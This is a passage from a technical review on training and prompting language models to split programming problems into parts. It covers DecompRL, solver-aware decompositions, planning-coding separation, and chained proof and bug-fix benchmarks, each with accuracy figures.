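| Model | Untrained, chain of thought | Untrained, splitting | Trained, chain of thought | Trained, splitting |
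|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.6% | 0.4% | 8.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.7% | 40.2% | 37.5% | 46.1% |

Splitting went from last place to first with both models. But its 8.6-point lead with Qwen3-4B is partly due to a weak baseline, because training with chains of thought made that model worse. Splitting beat the untrained chain of thought by 3.4 points. When both methods were trained longer, on the hardest problems and with more tokens, the lead shrank to 1.4 points (51.3% against 49.9%).

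The trained model also may not have consistently solved the parts one by one. It explicitly worked through every sub-problem in 72.1% of its answers before this longer training, but in only 42.6% afterwards. When Liang and colleagues rewarded only answers that kept to the format, the share rose to 92.1%, but accuracy was 45.2% rather than 51.3%. The sub-problems seem to have helped more as hints than as steps the model had to complete.

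### Splitting for a particular solver

Another approach is to train a model to imitate good decompositions. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a decomposition that is good in itself also helps the model that has to use it. In each task, the system has to find a program that turns the example inputs into the example outputs. For example, a program that turns [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. A splitter predicts the list after the next step, and a separate solver writes the operation that produces it.

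The correct list after the first step is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A splitter trained by imitation predicted [7, 0, 2, 3, −1]. Imitation training penalises this only lightly because three of the five numbers match. But the input contains two 1s, and no operation on single numbers can turn one of them into 0 and the other into −1, so the solver cannot write a correct solution for this step.

Zenkner and colleagues therefore also rewarded the splitter for producing intermediate lists from which a frozen solver could recover the right operation. On one set of list tasks, this splitter matched the reference step less often than one trained by imitation alone (31.7% against 79.2%), but the solver wrote the right operation more often (87.2% against 73.0%) and the system solved more whole tasks (73.6% against 66.5%). The two splitters did equally well on a set of text tasks where the order of steps was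 fixed, as one would expect if the gain came from choosing among possible splits.

The reference steps were still better overall, with the solver completing 94.7% of the list tasks when it received them directly. A small test with Llama 3.1 8B was consistent with the main result, with 69 of 200 tasks solved after training against the solver and 61 after the same amount of extra imitation. The eight-task difference is weak evidence because it comes from one training run. A splitter trained this way also needs retraining when the solver changes.

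A placeholder function's description may be clear to a person but still work poorly for the model that fills it in. DecompRL's splitter learns from that model's successes and failures, so it can adapt to the model, whereas a prompt with worked examples written by people cannot.

Imitation takes much less compute, however. *Recursive Language Models* trained its small root model on a larger model's examples in 48 GPU-hours, while a DecompRL run took two to three days on 80 GPUs. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) also used examples, fine-tuning 27-billion-parameter models on chains of made-up tasks to teach them to pass each successive task to a new call.

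Some systems try to reward the parts directly. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains one model to split tasks, solve the parts and write the rubrics that grade them. Training on the model's own rubric scores worked better than training on scores from an outside judge, which was needed only to teach the model to write rubrics.

*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model key pieces of a solution during training, such as the right data structure, and gradually withdrew them. The model's average accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 4.9 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

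### Whether strong models still need the structure

A strong model may already divide a problem well without instructions. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* tested this in November 2026 with numbered plans instead of placeholder functions. One model wrote a plan, and the same model or another one wrote the program. The table shows pass@1 on 175 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025.

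| Model writing the code | No plan | Its own plan | GPT-5.6 Sol's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4% | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7% | 50.7% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | 66.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved about two more problems when it wrote a plan first, but both DeepSeek models did worse. Models improved when a stronger model wrote the plan. A poor plan could hurt a model that did well alone, as when Qwen3.8-27B fell from 58.3% to 50.9% with plans from its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B. On a second benchmark, of single functions with strict requirements, GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from its own plans, rising from 36.9% to 41.2%.

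The researchers had switched off the models' thinking modes. A model that reasons at length before answering may already plan its solution, which would make an imposed plan even less useful. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) found only modest gains from changing such models' prompts.

Results on larger projects are similar. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system in which one agent expanded a short request into a specification, another built the application one feature at a time, and a third clicked through the result looking for bugs. Given a one-sentence request to build a video game maker, the system with Claude Opus 4.5 produced a game that worked. A single agent cost less than a twentieth as much, but its game did not respond to input.

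When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the division into features because the new model could stay coherent through the whole build without it. The engineer kept the planning agent because the builder attempted too little without it. The checking agent was still worth using, but only for parts of the build at the edge of what the model could do alone. This is one engineer's judgement of a few applications, but it suggests that with each new model, tasks must be harder before splitting them helps. PaT applies the same principle to single problems by splitting them only after a direct attempt fails.

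Some tasks are still well beyond that threshold. In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) combined existing problems into larger ones. In one set, models had to prove the correctness of a whole chain of Rust functions, each using the output of the one before. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 94% of single functions, 69% of pairs and 35% of chains of three. If it had proved each function in a chain independently at the 94% rate, it would have succeeded on about 83% of the chains of three. No model proved a chain of ten.

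The same thing happened with bug fixing. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed every bug it received alone, but only 78.6% of groups of three, where the bugs shared files and one repair could interfere with another.

Fang and colleagues did not test whether an imposed decomposition would help. In the proof tasks, though, the code was already divided into functions. The model had to add, among other things, each function's contract, a statement of what the function guarantees about its output. Solving each part in its own context would not remove the difficulty of writing these contracts, because a contract can be true of its function and still be too weak for the next function to rely on.
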